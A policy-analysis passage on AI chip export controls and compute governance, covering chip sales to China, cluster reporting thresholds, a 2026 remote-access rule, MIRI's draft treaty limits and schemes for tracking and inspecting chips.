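A rule could make the adjustment automatic by allowing sales of any chip more than a set number of years old. With a two-year lag, the buyer's best chip would have been 2.5 times slower than the frontier in 2024 and 3.5 times slower in 2026. With a four-year lag, it would now be nine times slower. President Trump's suggestion that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years amounts to a lag of about four years. But buyers would know exactly when each chip would become available, so the threat of a permanent ban would lose its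 force.

The gap per chip also overstates the buyer's disadvantage, because a buyer can use more chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the B300 had 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200.

### Is an old chip worth withholding?

President Trump called the H20 obsolete in August 2025 when he defended its sale. The chip did offer far less arithmetic per dollar than the B200. But the sale could still be harmful, because an old chip's value to a buyer under an embargo depends on what else the buyer can get.

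IFP's estimates for 2026 assume that American chip companies will make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips and Chinese companies 167,000. If American buyers get three-quarters of the American output and China gets none of it, the United States gains 5.17 million B300-equivalents and China gains 167,000, a ratio of about 31 to 1. If smugglers take 4% of the American output to China, China's total rises to about 443,000 and the ratio falls to about 12 to 1.

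The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong are a good test of the argument from obsolescence. At 3.54 H200s to a B300, they equal about 170,000 B300s, slightly more than IFP expected Chinese factories to make in the year. Assuming no smuggling, using them in China would cut the American lead in new computing power from 31 times to about 15 times. An American company could buy the same capacity for much less by choosing newer chips, but that doesn't help a Chinese company.

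Unlike older chips, the B30A, which Nvidia proposed for China in 2025, was a current design. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) describes it as half a B300 at about half the price. A training cluster built from B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from B300s. If China had made up the same share of Nvidia's sales as it did before the 2022 controls, the American lead in computing power would have fallen to about four times, and in IFP's most extreme scenario China would have come out slightly ahead. The B30A looks like a compromise under a limit on the TPP of a single chip, even though it was almost the best product available in price per unit of computing power.

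The main argument for selling Nvidia chips to China is that each one takes a sale from Huawei and slows the growth of China's chip industry. IFP replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so it would sell all of them anyway, and that Beijing will reserve customers for domestic suppliers whatever Washington allows. Events in 2026 mostly support this, since Chinese chips had long waiting lists and Beijing refused to admit most of the H200s. IFP also forecast that China's restrictions on Nvidia chips would be short-lived or become narrower, but 13 months later they still kept out most of the chips that the United States had approved.

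IFP's other argument has grown stronger. In October 2025, IFP warned that if chip factories reached their limits, each chip made for China would use memory and wafers that could have gone into a better chip for an American buyer. This was hypothetical at the time, but it happened in the 2026 shortage.

Controls also have a longer-term drawback, because they give the buyer a reason to build its own industry. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Britain failed completely to keep its textile machinery from American and European rivals during the industrial revolution, and they doubt that any gap in performance will last. IFP would answer that it is better to withhold the tools for making chips, and it recommends tighter limits on those. The two views are compatible if controls on finished chips delay the buyer by only a few years. How much that delay matters depends on what AI systems can do by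 the end of it, which can't be determined from the economics of chips.

### Limits on clusters and counts

Some rules apply to a group of chips instead of a single model. The best-known threshold was in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked. It required companies to tell the government about any cluster of machines in one data centre, linked by fast connections, that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second for training AI.

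Reaching 10^20 operations a second at 8-bit precision took 50,000 H100s, which cost about $1.5 billion at $30,000 each. The order did not specify a precision, so a company that counted 16-bit operations could have had twice as many chips before having to report. By Epoch AI's estimates, the world's whole stock of AI chips was enough for at most 32 clusters of that size at the end of 2023, and for about 330 by September 2025. With B200s, a company could reach 10^20 operations a second with 20,000 chips, for about $740 million.

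A reporting rule therefore reaches more owners every year, most of them further and further from the frontier, whereas a sales limit keeps buyers at the same level while others move ahead. The reporting rule's growing reach is the more immediate problem for a regulator with a fixed staff.

The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres will drift in the same way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that its limit of 12 million TPP applies to the computing power that a data centre provides to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule adds up the computing power of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the chips over many sites, as the H20's buyers could have tried to do. Before this rule, providing computing power over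 a network did not count as an export, a position the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took in 2009 and confirmed in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the change is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

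In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty with a far stricter threshold. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. The next table shows roughly how many chips reach each limit.

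| Chip | 2023 order (10^20 operations a second) | November 2026 rule (12 million TPP) | MIRI draft (16 H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 800,000 | 6,000 | 127 |
| A100 | 160,000 | 2,400 | 51 |
| H100 | 50,000 | 760 | 16 |
| B200 | 20,000 | 300 | 6 |
| Rubin | 5,700 | 86 | 2 |

The V100 figures use the chip's 16-bit speed. In 2023, MIRI's limit would have covered anyone with three standard servers of eight H100s. It now covers anyone with one server of eight B200s, or with two Rubin chips. MIRI wants a limit so low that nobody could train a dangerous model in secret, and covering more owners doesn't interfere with that. A hidden cluster at the limit, sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed, would do about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year, so it would need about five years to reach 10^24.

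### Tracking chips and checking their use

Enforcing a limit on clusters requires knowing where the chips are. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check compliance without restricting ordinary computers. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep enough records to prove which training run had produced those weights, and inspectors would check the records against the saved copies. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could gather a large number of untracked ones.

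Inspectors could examine a random sample of an owner's chips. If a secret run uses c of an owner's N chips and the inspectors examine s of them, the chance of finding at least one that took part is

1 − (1 − c/N)^s.

Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and secretly uses some of them for 90 days to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, running them at 40% of peak speed. The table shows how large a sample inspectors need for a 95% chance of catching the run.

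| Chip | Chips in the secret run | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,300 | 28 |
| H100 | 3,200 | 91 |
| B200 | 1,300 | 230 |

The same run takes up a smaller part of the data centre when the chips are faster, so inspectors have to examine about eight times as many B200s as A100s to find it. The work is still manageable, but it grows with each chip generation. Inspectors looking for a fixed level of capability instead of a fixed number of FLOP would also have to allow for better algorithms.

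IFP recommends a simpler check on location, in which a computer at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. IFP thinks this would work without new hardware, and it proposes looser export limits for chips with the feature to encourage manufacturers to add it. The method might have helped locate the 50,000 or so chips that Nvidia could not find in Megaspeed's data centres, but it would not show what a chip is doing.

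### Old chips below the limit

A registry that began today would have no record of chips already sold, and many of those might lack the necessary software. But if the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips that exist now will make up about 6% of the total in three years, even if none fails. That is a small gap for a government that wants to know which companies lead.

Old chips are a larger problem for a government that worries about a particular dangerous ability. Its regulator still needs to know where a seven-year-old chip is, even if the owner has reasonably written it off. Of the 1.6 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2023, about 1.1 million will still work in 2030 if 5% fail each year, although most will be past the age at which owners now replace them. One per cent of those still working could train a model with 10^25 FLOP in about a month.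 Better algorithms also make old chips more useful. If the FLOP needed for a given ability keep halving every eight months, then three years from now a hidden cluster at MIRI's limit will be able to do as much with its 2×10^23 FLOP a year as 4.5×10^24 FLOP would allow today.

A limit on single chips can also miss old ones. The V100 has a TPP of 2,000, so a registry with a cutoff of 4,800 would ignore it. But 6,000 V100s add up to 12 million TPP, and in March 2026 they would have cost about $1 million, including the used equipment to run them. The same total takes 300 B200s, which cost about $11 million. Even the 128-chip cluster that Cao and colleagues built as a research project is almost exactly at MIRI's limit. The old chips would be much less useful for training than their TPP implies. They would also draw about 1.8 megawatts, five times as much as the B200s, and inspectors could look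 for that power use in electricity records.

Counting each owner's total computing power would close this gap, but only if owners reported every sale, and someone selling a $60 chip has little reason to. American export law already applies to a chip for as long as it works. Under the November rule, a later owner who changes how a covered chip is used may need a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. But this requirement depends on what the owner knows, and no public register shows where the chips have gone.

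The obvious time to stop tracking a chip is when it is destroyed. Data centres could have to certify that they have destroyed retired chips, as many already do for old disks. This would waste hardware that schools and small laboratories could use, and it would end the second-hand market that lenders are counting on. A government could instead buy the oldest chips and scrap them. At March 2026 prices, enough V100s to match one H100 cost about $480, while a used H100 cost $18,500. Large purchases would raise the price, which would help by bringing more old chips out of storage.
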